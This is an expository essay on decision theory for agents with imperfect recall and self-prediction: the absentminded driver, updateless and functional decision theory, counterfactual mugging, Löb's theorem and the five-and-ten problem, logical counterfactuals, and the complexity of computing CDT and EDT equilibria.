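A conflict does appear if "recomputing" means making a new plan for the situation as the driver now knows it. Just after he reads "chile", the best plan for the road ahead is to continue with probability 2/3. He can't carry out that plan, because by the time he reaches an exit he won't know which road he is on. Under Dai's theory, recomputing means solving the original problem again, including both menus and both roads, and then taking the act that the solution gives for the present input.

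An agent of this kind can still learn from experience. In another example from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent draws balls without replacement from an urn with five red and five white, and states a probability of red before each draw. Its score is higher the more probability it gave to the colour drawn. Its input is the list of balls drawn so far, and the best map gives the share of red among the balls that remain, which is 1/2 for an empty list and 4/9 after one red ball. An ordinary Bayesian would reach the same answers by updating, while the updateless agent works out in advance what to say after each possible history.

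### A branch that did not happen

The two methods give different answers when the agent's choice matters in a situation that its evidence has ruled out. Counterfactual mugging is the standard example. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives the agent $10,000 if so. The coin has landed heads, and Omega has explained the setup and is asking for the $100.

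An agent who updates on the coin landing heads has no reason to pay, because paying costs $100 and it could have received the $10,000 only on tails. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100, and the world program gives heads and tails a weight of 1/2 each. If the agent pays when asked and Omega predicts perfectly, it ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 either way. So the updateless agent pays. Paying is still better on average if Omega predicts poorly, as long as Omega is just over one percentage point more likely to reward a payer than a refuser on tails. Being a payer gains an average of $5,000 times that difference in probability, and costs an average of $50.

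*Another attempt to explain UDT*, a 2010 LessWrong post, presents this as a consequence of never updating. By assumption, the agent's decision affects both branches, and their weights stay equal after the agent learns which one it is in. The post also describes a way of thinking about Sleeping Beauty in which she regards herself as both of her copies and acts as if there were no fact about whether it is Monday or Tuesday.

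But this requires more of the agent than the driver's problem does. The driver may be at either exit, and when he is on the road, he expects to lose nothing by following his plan, since at 2/3 he is indifferent between exiting and continuing. The agent in counterfactual mugging knows that the coin landed heads and that paying will leave it $100 poorer. To pay, it has to give weight to a branch it knows is not real, or regard paying as part of a policy that it should judge from before the toss.

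### If the agent might be the prediction

A causal theorist can try to reach the same choices without giving weight to unreal branches. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who thinks she may be the predictor's simulation can have a causal reason to take one box. Cooper and colleagues work through the case where she thinks this has a probability of 1/2. The expected causal gain is $500,000 from taking one box and $500 from taking both.

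The same idea applies to counterfactual mugging if Omega predicts by simulating the request. An agent whom Omega asks for $100 may be the real agent, if the coin landed heads, or a simulation, if it landed tails. The two cases are equally frequent, so a thirder gives each a probability of 1/2. If she cares about the real agent's money, paying loses $100 in the first case and gains $10,000 in the second. Her expected gain is $5,000 and her expected loss is $50, as in the updateless calculation. She doesn't need to care about anything she knows is unreal to reach this result.

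The scheme also covers a less accurate predictor. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and simulates the agent on tails. Its forecast is right 75 per cent of the time. As a plan, taking one box is worth $750,000 and taking both is worth $251,000. The agent faces the same uncertainty as Sleeping Beauty, with one occasion to choose on heads and two on tails. A thirder gives a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer gives 1/4. By causal reasoning, taking one box is therefore worth about $333,000 more than taking both for the thirder and $249,000 more for the halfer.

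Cooper and colleagues then ask how far this extends. In their general setting, other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy through some function. An example with two twins, Dorothea and Theodora, shows why simple copying may not be enough. Theodora decides twice, forgetting the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only Theodora defects. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability

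1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Dorothea can imagine that at each waking, Theodora runs three simulations of her, does what most of them do with probability 5/6, and otherwise does the opposite. There are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder assigns probability 6/7 to being simulated. Three policies are stable for a causal reasoner with these beliefs. Always defecting is worth about 2.08 as a plan, cooperating with probability 0.36 is worth 1.68, and cooperating with probability 0.88 is worth 2.19. The last is the best possible plan, and the one at 0.36 is the worst. As with the driver, the best plan is stable for a causal reasoner, but bad plans can be stable too.

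The results of Cooper and colleagues say when such beliefs are available:

| How the rest of the world depends on the agent's policy | What follows for CDT |
|---|---|
| A polynomial with no negative coefficients | Simulations reproduce the dependence exactly, and every best plan passes the causal test |
| Any continuous function | Models with more and more simulations come as close as one likes, and some of their stable policies approach the best plans |
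| Any differentiable function | Suitable beliefs exist without a full simulation model, and every best plan passes |
| A function with jumps | In at least one problem, no reasonable beliefs make the only best plan pass |

In the differentiable case, each dependent part of the world is weighted by how strongly it responds to a small change in the agent's policy. In the result about jumps, beliefs count as reasonable if they meet two conditions. First, the agent must give some probability to being any exact copy of her that might exist, and think her act makes the copy more likely to act the same way. Second, she must give no probability to being in a situation that never occurs. All the positive results also assume that the parts of the world that depend on her randomise independently each time they act.

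The mathematics does not establish that she ought to hold these beliefs. If the predictor runs a simulation that can't tell it is one, some doubt about whether she is the simulation seems unavoidable. If the predictor works from notes or from her genes, there may be nothing in the predictor's head that she could be. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might identify with anything certain to act exactly as she does, since how a thing functions may be what matters. This is hard to accept in the case of twins whose shoes have different colours. Each can see which twin she is, so a causal reasoner can justify cooperating only by giving some probability to being someone whose shoes are not the colour she sees.

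On the simulation view, a single choice influences either the forecast or the real act, and the agent doesn't know which, whereas in functional decision theory one output determines both.

### Leaving money on the table

The main objection to acausal theories is that their followers turn down gains they could now bring about. Schwarz makes it with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see the million. She would leave with $1,001,000 if she took both boxes, but functional decision theory recommends taking only the box with the million. The rationale is that if the theory recommended taking both, the predictor would have foreseen this and left that box empty, and she would have got $1,000. Schwarz objects that the theory ranks her options by what the box would contain if the theory recommended something else, and treats the money she can see as irrelevant.

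Defenders reply by comparing how agents fare. If the predictor is accurate, agents who would take both boxes on seeing the million hardly ever see it, while those who would leave the thousand behind nearly always do. The standard answer from causal theorists, given by Joyce in 1999, is that the problem rewards irrationality, and a rational person may be unlucky enough to face a predictor who punishes rational people. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that such problems exist. For example, a predictor could reward only agents who always pick the alphabetically first option, but that wouldn't make it a good way to decide. They argue that Newcomb's problem is different because its predictor pays for the act she foresees, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box.

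This answers the charge of unfairness better than it answers Schwarz. A causal theorist can agree that it pays to be someone who will take one box, and would advise an agent to become such a person before the forecast if she could. But he denies that a profitable disposition makes every act it produces rational. Resolute choosers face the same challenge in the toxin puzzle, where they are supposed to drink the toxin after they have received the money. The policy's success settles the matter only for those who already think we should evaluate policies rather than individual acts.

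Followers of these theories also don't always come out ahead. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes a prisoner's dilemma between computer programs. Mutual cooperation gives each program 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other gets 0. You submit one program, and Omega supplies the rest, all of which follow timeless decision theory. They know what you submitted, but each of them is as likely to face another of its own kind as to face yours. If you submit a program that follows CDT, each of Omega's programs expects 5/2 = 2.5 from cooperating, because its own kind will cooperate too, and 1 from defecting, because then everyone defects. So it cooperates, and your program defects and gets 6. A program following timeless decision theory would have got 5. Yudkowsky replied that he had designed the theory for problems where the payoff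 depends only on which decision the agent makes, whereas Omega's programs respond to how the agent's decision depends on theirs. That restriction is fair, but it means the argument from success applies only to the problems the theory was designed for.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the agent who leaves the thousand as cooperating with her past self. This interpretation keeps the theory's recommendations but drops the claim that they follow from a better account of what an act achieves. It makes good sense for someone who would have wanted to bind herself before the forecast. It requires more of the agent in counterfactual mugging, because she may first hear of the coin after it has landed. In that case her past self made no plan for her to keep, and if she pays, she is following a plan she would have made had anyone asked her in time.

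## Reasoning about outputs that one's procedure does not give

An agent chooses a procedure's output by comparing what would happen under each possible output. But a fixed procedure with a fixed input has only one output. If the driver's program returns 2/3 given his three payoffs, then "it returns 1/2" is false in the same way as "17 × 23 = 400", and no course of events could make it true. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would hold if a fixed procedure returned an output that it does not return. The driver relies on one when he reasons that his trip would be worth only 1.25 if his program returned 1/2.

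He can't use the usual tools to check whether he is right. In classical logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so a conditional saying that the trip would be worth a million is just as true as his. The probability of B given A is undefined once he is certain that A is false. Lewis's account of counterfactuals considers the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true, but here A is true in no possible world. Jackson's example of the person on the roof doesn't raise this problem, because someone with no wish to die could still jump.

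### The five-and-ten problem

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) show how badly this reasoning can fail, using an agent that may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. The agent knows its own program and the program that represents the world, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the 10.

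The design looks safe, since nobody would expect a proof that the 5 pays more. But let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0", and suppose that P has a proof:

1. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the 5.
2. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
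4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.

The four steps above show that P is true if it is provable, but not that it is provable. Showing that takes a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, about formal systems that can do arithmetic and reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" for a given statement, it can also prove the statement itself. The agent knows its own program, so its system can carry out the four steps and prove that P is true if provable. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

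The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove that L is provable, and by combining this with L it can prove P. By step 4, P is true. So if L is provable, P is true, which is what L states. The system has now proved L, so L is provable, and P follows.

The agent makes no logical error. It assigns 0 to the 10 because it does not take the 10, and the conditional it acts on is true, so further thought will not correct the agent. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) adds that an adversary could exploit this by giving the agent such a proof. People rarely get stuck in this way. Someone who knows she will take the 10 may think that if she took the 5, she would have to be blind. That prediction is absurd but harmless, because it is about the worse option.

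The same circular reasoning can have a good result. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that read each other's code before they play. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with this rule. But if a proof exists that FairBot cooperates with its copy, FairBot will find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate.

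Agents that do not search for proofs can face the same difficulty. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form certain sentences about its own knowledge or beliefs, and proposes two logics that avoid this. Consistency is useful, but it is not enough for an agent to work out what it would get by taking a bill that it will not take.

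### Defying proofs about oneself

One possible cause is the default, since the agent needs a proof to take the 5 but not to take the 10. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider an agent that acts on the first proof it finds about what the two bills pay, whether that proof leads it to take the 5 or the 10. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the 10, because in this simple world the correct statement is very easy to prove. However, spurious proofs can also be short, and they hardly get longer as the world becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated world the shortest proof may be a spurious one that bypasses the complications.

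*Achilles Heels* also describes a stronger safeguard, in which the agent defies any proof that it will take a given act. Suppose it takes the 10 whenever it proves that it will take the 5, and takes the 5 whenever it proves that it will take the 10. Step 1 of the argument then fails. Even if P has a proof, the agent might first find a proof that it will take the 5, and take the 10 in response. The agent's system can't rule this out, because a proof that the agent takes the 5 would make the system inconsistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

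Modal updateless decision theory uses a related idea. An act counts as possible if the agent cannot prove that it won't perform the act, so even a deterministic agent has several possible acts to compare. Demski cites the theory in comments on the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) as evidence that logical counterfactuals make sense in at least some simple models.

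These methods protect an agent by limiting what it can prove about itself, but an agent that can prove a great deal about its predictor may still choose badly. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is a weaker reasoner than the agent. The agent can calculate the prediction, so it treats the closed box's contents as known and takes both boxes. The predictor may foresee this and leave the closed box empty. Demski accepts that formal versions of functional decision theory fail on such problems.

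### Uncertainty and random exploration

An agent that hasn't finished its calculation can still assign a probability to each possible output, and conditional probabilities are then well defined. Standard Bayesian theory doesn't allow this. It gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that knew its own program would already know its act. Logical induction, a method that Garrabrant and others developed, assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Demski regards it as substantial progress, but says it has so far produced only a conditional like the one in EDT.

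A well-defined conditional can also be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is almost certain to take the left-hand path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and much else would go wrong. The agent therefore expects going right to be terrible, whatever lies along that path. If this is its only reason for always going left, its reasoning has failed, though every probability involved may be correct. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't help much either. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the usual spurious proof for the case in which it does.

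Another proposal is to have the agent occasionally try each act at random and learn from the results. This only works if the agent can't predict when it will act at random, because otherwise it may treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. But an unpredictable act may have different consequences from the same act done as a matter of policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her program. Stealing might benefit her as a rare random act that the interviewer can't foresee or chooses to overlook, but if she stole as a normal act, she would not get the job.

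The driver can be misled in the same way. Suppose he has no coin and always continues, except that on rare occasions, independently at each exit, something makes him do the opposite. Over a great many recorded trips, about half his departures from the highway occur at the first exit and half at the second, so he gets 2 on average when he leaves and about 1 when he continues. Based on this record, he switches to always leaving. He then gets 0 at the first exit, but on the rare occasions when he drives past it he gets 4 at the second, so the record now favors continuing. The record correctly measures the effect of one unusual act, which is the effect considered in the single-choice test of Aumann and his colleagues. To find out how well a different rule would do, he would have to try the same act at both exits on a given trip, which would require him to remember what he was trying.

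### Setting the output by hand

Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operation that takes any logical statement and updates an agent's beliefs as if it were true. For example, it might give the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would hold if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define such an operation, so they give the agent a diagram like the one Yudkowsky drew for the two calculators, with a node for the output of its own procedure. The agent picks the act *a* that maximises

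E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)),

where V is the payoff, P the agent's beliefs, G the diagram and x its observations. The "do" instruction, which Judea Pearl introduced for causal diagrams, sets a node to a chosen value and changes only what lies downstream of it.

This deals with the five-and-ten problem. If the agent sets its output to "take the 10", the arrow from the output to the payoff gives 10, whatever the agent could prove about its real output. The method relies on someone drawing the diagram correctly. Pearl explained how to discover causal arrows by observation and experiment, but nobody can run an experiment in which 17 × 23 has a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding logical dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* also says that a full version needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and of when algorithms are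 similar.

When a predictor models the agent's actual procedure, the agent can't avoid the impossible supposition by asking what would happen if it used a different procedure. It would also have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if the actual procedure behaved like the replacement, which is the original supposition again.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a version of his referee's report on the paper, doubts that anyone has a good model for supposing impossible things. Mathematicians do this when they prove something by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, including the contradiction. An agent who reasoned like that would conclude that if its theory recommended taking both boxes, the closed box would contain nothing, a million dollars and a round square. Philosophers have tried to avoid this by adding impossible worlds to the possible ones, as Daniel Nolan did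 in 1997, and *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) continues this line of work. But an impossible world is useful to the agent only if most things in it stay as they are. When MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which a simple sum comes out differently, he finds either that all of mathematics has changed, and the laws of nature with it, or that every statement is true.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people reason comfortably about the twin prime conjecture being false, though that may well be a contradiction. This is weak support, because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent may know what its procedure returns. Their better reply is that the agent doesn't need to know what arithmetic would be like if a sum came out differently, only how a predictor's forecast would change with the agent's output.

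Even that narrower question requires deciding what to hold fixed. Schwarz asks whether an agent who supposes a different output for one problem may keep her output for another problem as it was. If she may not, she might choose an act in the first problem because of the benefits of a different act in the second. He also imagines a man deciding whether to have children. Having them would make his life miserable, but he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had recommended having none, he might not exist, so the theory recommends that he have children. A defender could reply that the formula sets the output only for particular beliefs and observations, and that the father's were surely different. But the defender then has to say how different they must be for the son to suppose a change in his own choice without also supposing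 one in his father's.

It can also be unclear which part of a calculation to change. Suppose Omega, in a version of counterfactual mugging, uses the parity of a digit of pi instead of a coin. To predict what an agent would do if an even digit were odd, Omega can simulate her and tell the simulation that the digit is odd. But the simulated agent might work out the digit in her head and notice the lie, so Omega would have to alter that calculation too. Martín Soto, quoted in a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, thinks there is no principled way to identify the part of a computation that computes the parity.

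Demski thinks other decision theories face the same problem. If the physical world follows mathematical laws, he argues, a claim about what would happen if an agent acted differently is ultimately a claim about mathematics too. Another commenter replies that we can imagine changing the state of a physical system and then letting the same laws run. That seems right for a single act, and it is roughly what Pearl's do-operator describes. But it doesn't help us suppose that a procedure gives a different output everywhere it runs.

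### When are two choices outputs of one procedure?

MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the sign means "negative" in the foreign country, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer, but if it means "positive" there, both calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. The foreign calculator is physically the same in either case. So if running the same algorithm depends on how we interpret the outputs, then so does what an agent should do when a predictor simulates her. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) repeats the example.

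*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) replies that the agent needs only a relabelling that turns the inputs and outputs of one process into those of the other. She doesn't need to know whether the algorithms are really the same. For the calculators, the relabelling adds or removes a minus sign, and anyone who knows it can work out one display from the other under either interpretation.

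The agent has to know which relabelling applies. Suppose the twin in Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma reasons exactly as I do, but her buttons are wired in reverse, so that she takes the thousand dollars whenever her reasoning returns "decline" and declines it whenever her reasoning returns "take". If my reasoning returns "decline", she takes and I get nothing, whereas if it returns "take", she declines and I get $1,001,000. The dependence is as strong as before, but now I should take. The right choice depends on how her physical act varies with mine, which neither of us can change by reinterpreting the buttons.

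A more serious worry is that there may be too many relabellings. With enough freedom, one could match the states of almost any complicated process to the steps of the agent's algorithm. MacAskill suggests that some part of the US economy might happen to match, in which case the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with her decision. Demski agrees that a good account should not have this result. The pragmatic version counts a relabelling only if the agent can find it, test it and gain by acting on it, and nobody has produced one for the economy. This rule is sensible for deciding what to consider, but it doesn't explain why an undiscovered match with the economy would be a coincidence while a match with a simulation is not.

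**A copy with one changed line.** Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent controls an exact copy completely and that her control drops off sharply as the resemblance weakens, but they ask how this would work. The number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much control she loses. If the driver's program has a line that runs only when a payoff is negative, changing that line makes no difference on his road, where no payoff is negative. But one changed line can matter to the two numbered copies who each get $10 if they pick different letters. Their shared program considers the two best rules in a fixed order and takes the first. If someone reverses that order in copy 2, copy 1 follows "1 picks A, 2 picks B" while copy 2 follows "1 picks B, 2 picks A", so both pick A and get nothing. The same change would make no difference in any problem without a tie for the best rule.

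The pragmatic version therefore accepts partial matches. Two negotiators from the same culture may respond alike to a low offer and differ in everything else, and that is enough if the decision is only about low offers. When the agent can't inspect the other process, she can test it on varied inputs and look for cases where it behaves differently from her own. She starts from the act that CDT recommends and switches only if a match would make another act better, after weighting that benefit by the probability that the match is real.

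With Lewis's payoffs, let w be the probability that the other player's choice follows the agent's own, rather than staying the same whatever she does. Declining then gains her 1,000,000w − 1,000 dollars on average, so it is better whenever w exceeds 0.001. This threshold is as low as the one under EDT, and even a quite imperfect copy can meet it.

**A predictor that uses a correlated trait.** The weight w does not measure the strength of a correlation. MacAskill imagines a predictor who has noticed that Scots tend to take one box and the English both, and who bases her forecasts on nationality alone. She doesn't run or model anyone's reasoning, so functional decision theory seems to recommend taking both boxes. He thinks most ways of predicting people also work without running or modeling their reasoning. If so, the theory recommends taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem,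 which was supposed to motivate it. Its defenders could claim that the forecast still depends on the agent's choice in their special sense, but he says that without an account of that dependence, the theory is a "promissory note".

Demski is willing to take both boxes when the predictor's method is this crude, but he says nationality might be connected to reasoning in some cases. Perhaps a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it shaped how they think about such choices. If one of these Scots supposes a different output, he should also suppose that the others choose differently, though this may be too small a change to affect the forecast. The pragmatic version also recommends taking both boxes, and a Scot who does so gets the best result, $1,001,000. It recommends the same when a gene correlates 99.9 per cent with taking both boxes, because nobody has seen the gene change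 with the decision. These replies are consistent, but they require giving up the simple claim that a reliable forecast is enough reason to take one box.

MacAskill also objects that the theory's advice would change abruptly. If a simple physical cause of both the choice and the money gradually became more like a predictor over a series of cases, a tiny physical change would at some point switch the recommendation from two boxes to one. Demski answers that every theory that maximises expected value switches when one option overtakes another. This answer works only if the connection comes in degrees. In Newcomb's problem, the advantage of taking one box is again 1,000,000w − 1,000 dollars. If w rises gradually, the recommendation switches where the two options are worth the same, which is harmless. If a process either runs the agent's algorithm or does not, the advantage jumps from −$1,000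 to $999,000 in a single step, and MacAskill's objection stands.

The pragmatic version recommends different choices against different predictors. It recommends taking both boxes against the nationality-based predictor, usually both against a shrewd person who judges by instinct, and one against a full simulation. An agent clever enough to detect that she is being simulated would take one box in the simulation and both in reality. The recommendation for the shrewd person is hard to reconcile with the weighting rule, because a chance of just over one in a thousand that his judgment really follows her decision would be enough to favour one box.

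*Pragmatic FDT* claims to do without logical counterfactuals. But its agent, when evaluating a rule, assumes that adopting the rule would also set the matching process, which the paper concedes in a footnote is in effect another "do" instruction. The proposal's contribution is a practical way of drawing the diagram. The footnotes also list cases where the proposal would fail, such as an Omega that rewards the agent for choosing its second-best option, or a match that exists only if the agent can't find it.

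### What the driver has to suppose

The driver example avoids most of the difficulties in judging whether two decisions come from the same procedure. The same man decides at both exits, so there is no notation to translate, and the number of times he decides is given in the story. If he has grown tired between the exits, he may be like a copy with one changed line, but that only raises the ordinary question of whether he still reasons in the same way.

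He still has to compare outputs, and he could go wrong just as the agent with the two bills does. Suppose he has no coin, continues by default, and exits only if he can prove that exiting gets him more. Let P now be "if I exit, I get 0, and if I continue, I get −1". If P is provable, he exits and gets 0, and the second half of P is true because he doesn't continue. By Löb's theorem, he can prove P, so he exits into the disastrous area.

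In the bar, the driver avoids this problem because he calculates the value of each option from 4p − 3p², not from facts about his own program. The formula gives a value for any p, including those his program will never return. Demski and Garrabrant observe that describing a problem before supplying the agent already divides the world into the agent and everything else, which is most of the work of evaluating options the agent won't choose. The decision tree makes this division for the driver, but it doesn't settle the dispute over the single-choice test.

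Neither comparison requires him to suppose anything impossible. He can imagine acting differently at one exit alone, since a slip of the hand could cause that. To compare whole rules, he can suppose, as Schwarz suggests in his report, that he is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice. There could be a driver who continues with probability 1/2, and if our driver were of that kind, he would be so at both exits. The same supposition works for a predictor who has studied the agent, because she would then have studied a different kind of person. It doesn't work for a twin at the far end of the universe who came to reason the same way independently, because she would be the same even if the agent were different. To make the twin's choice vary too, the agent has to suppose that their common procedure returns something it does not.

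## Computing strategies under imperfect recall, and a laboratory test

After an agent decides what to assume about her other choices, she still has to find a strategy that fits the assumption, and this is much easier under some assumptions than others. Computer scientists study the problem because programs can have imperfect recall too. Tewolde and colleagues mention poker programs that discard unimportant details of earlier play to model the current hand in more detail, and a driving assistant that is not allowed to store information about the driver.

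### Equilibria for a single agent

Tewolde and colleagues call a strategy an EDT equilibrium if the agent cannot raise her expected payoff by changing her rule at any one information set, where the new rule applies every time she meets that set. Let U(μ) be the expected payoff of strategy μ, judged from the start, and let μ[I → α] be the strategy that uses the lottery α at information set I and agrees with μ everywhere else. The condition is

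U(μ) ≥ U(μ[I → α]) for every I and every α.

For a CDT equilibrium, the agent considers changing one act only. For each action a at information set I, she calculates

Σ P(h | μ) × U(μ | h, a),

where the sum runs over the decision points h in I. P(h | μ) is the probability of reaching h, and U(μ | h, a) is what she expects if she takes a at h and follows μ afterwards. The strategy is a CDT equilibrium if, at every information set, it uses only actions for which this sum is highest. For the driver, the sum is his single-choice value without the division by 1 + q.

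In games with several players, both definitions hold the other players' strategies fixed. A Nash equilibrium is stricter because it requires that no player can gain even by changing their whole strategy. For a single agent, a Nash equilibrium is the best plan.

Every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium, since an agent who can't gain by changing her whole strategy can't gain by changing part of it. Every EDT equilibrium is also a CDT equilibrium, by the slope argument. If changing one act would help, then slightly changing the rule throughout the information set would help too.

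Neither statement holds in reverse. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* gives an example in which the agent picks L, C or R at one information set, which she may reach twice, and X or Y at another. If l, c, r, x and y are the probabilities of these actions, her expected payoff is 5lrx + ry.

| Strategy | Payoff | CDT equilibrium | EDT equilibrium | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
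| C, and X | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| R, and Y | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| L or R by a fair coin, and X | 5/4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, the agent needs L on one visit and R on the other to earn anything, so changing a single act gains her nothing. Under EDT, she can consider tossing a coin on both visits, which gives her 5/4. In the second row, she gains only if she both tosses the coin and switches to X. Even under EDT she changes one information set at a time, so she stays at 1.

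CDT and EDT equilibria coincide without absentmindedness, and EDT and Nash equilibria coincide when each player has only one information set.

### How far payoffs can fall

Both kinds of equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan. Picking left twice, which yields 1, would still be an equilibrium of both kinds if the forgetful shooter got a million instead of 2 for picking right twice.

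A CDT equilibrium can be poor even with a single information set. Tewolde and colleagues describe a driver with three indistinguishable exits who gets 6 for leaving at the third and 0 otherwise. If he continues with probability c at each exit, his expected payoff is 6c²(1 − c). Always leaving gets him 0, yet it is a CDT equilibrium because if he continued once, he would leave at the second exit and still get 0. Under EDT, he would see that tossing a fair coin at every exit has an expected payoff of 0.75. His best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 8/9.

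Some problems have a floor under their EDT equilibria. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* considers problems with a special target strategy. Whatever the agent is doing now, if she switched one information set at a time to the target, the average payoff of these switches would be at least λ times the optimum minus m times her current payoff. At an EDT equilibrium, no such switch improves on her current payoff u, so u is at least λ × optimum − m × u. Rearranging gives

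u ≥ λ/(1 + m) × optimum.

With λ = 1 and m = 1, for example, every EDT equilibrium is worth at least half the optimum.

### How hard it is to find each one

An agent's expected payoff under imperfect recall is a polynomial in her action probabilities, and one can turn any polynomial into such a decision problem. Finding her best plan is therefore as hard as maximizing an arbitrary polynomial over the allowed probabilities.

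Computer scientists compare such tasks by placing them in complexity classes. A task is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in it, so that a fast method for this task would give a fast method for every other task in the class. The classes that matter for a lone agent are these:

- **P** contains tasks that an algorithm can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.
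- **NP** contains yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, though finding one may take far longer. Most researchers believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete questions.
- **PLS** contains searches in which each step improves a score and the search stops when no neighbouring option scores higher. Each step is quick, but there may be exponentially many.
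- **CLS** contains searches of this kind over a continuous range of options, where the slope can guide each step. It lies inside PLS, and researchers believe it is smaller.

Exact answers can require irrational probabilities, so most of the results allow a margin of error. A fine margin can shrink exponentially as the decision tree grows, while a coarse one shrinks only as an inverse power of the tree's size.

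| Task for a lone agent | Fine margin | Coarse margin |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether any strategy reaches a target payoff | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find an EDT equilibrium, with a fixed limit on the actions at each information set | PLS-complete | In P |
| Find a CDT equilibrium | CLS-complete | In P |

Without the limit on actions, no fast method can find EDT equilibria, even to within a coarse margin, unless NP equals ZPP, which few researchers expect. ZPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve quickly on average and always correctly. Deciding exactly whether some strategy reaches a target payoff is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that ask whether real numbers exist that satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities. This class is at least as hard as NP.

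The ordering makes sense given what the agent has to check. To confirm a CDT equilibrium, she can try each action at each information set, because the value of changing one act is linear in its probabilities. To confirm an EDT equilibrium, she has to find the highest point of a curve at each set, and the curve may have several peaks. To confirm the best plan, she has to find the highest point over all the sets together. She can look for a CDT equilibrium by repeatedly moving her probabilities uphill and stopping where the slope no longer offers an improvement. She doesn't need to know whether there is a higher peak elsewhere.

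*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that deciding whether some CDT equilibrium reaches a given payoff is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. The best plan is itself a CDT equilibrium, so this is as hard as deciding whether any plan reaches that payoff.

The gap widens with several players. A Nash equilibrium may not exist. The chase between the driver and the policeman has none, and because each of them has only one information set, it has no EDT equilibrium either. Deciding whether either kind of equilibrium exists to within a margin is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?" Researchers believe this class is harder than NP. The exact versions are at least as hard as any problem in ∃ℝ.

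Lambert and colleagues proved that a CDT equilibrium always exists, and finding one to within a small margin of error is PPAD-complete. The class PPAD includes problems of finding a point whose existence is guaranteed by a fixed-point theorem, such as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game without forgetting. Allowing players to forget therefore does not move the problem into a harder complexity class, as long as each player changes only one act at a time.

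Tewolde and colleagues also show that all their hardness results hold even without chance events in the game tree, because an absentminded player can supply the randomness. For example, a player who gains only by acting differently on two visits to the same information set will choose each of the two actions there with probability 1/2.

They ask whether these results make CDT more suitable for agents with limited computing power, and leave the question open. The results give such an agent a reason to search by CDT's standard, but not to believe that her other choices would stay the same if she chose differently now. She can use the CDT search without that belief, by collecting several equilibria and keeping the one with the highest value as judged from the start.

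### What a memory would be worth

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* measures how much forgetting hurts an agent by dividing her payoff with perfect recall by her payoff without it. With perfect recall, the original driver gets home every night and earns 4. His best plan without it earns 4/3, so this ratio, his value of recall, is 3.

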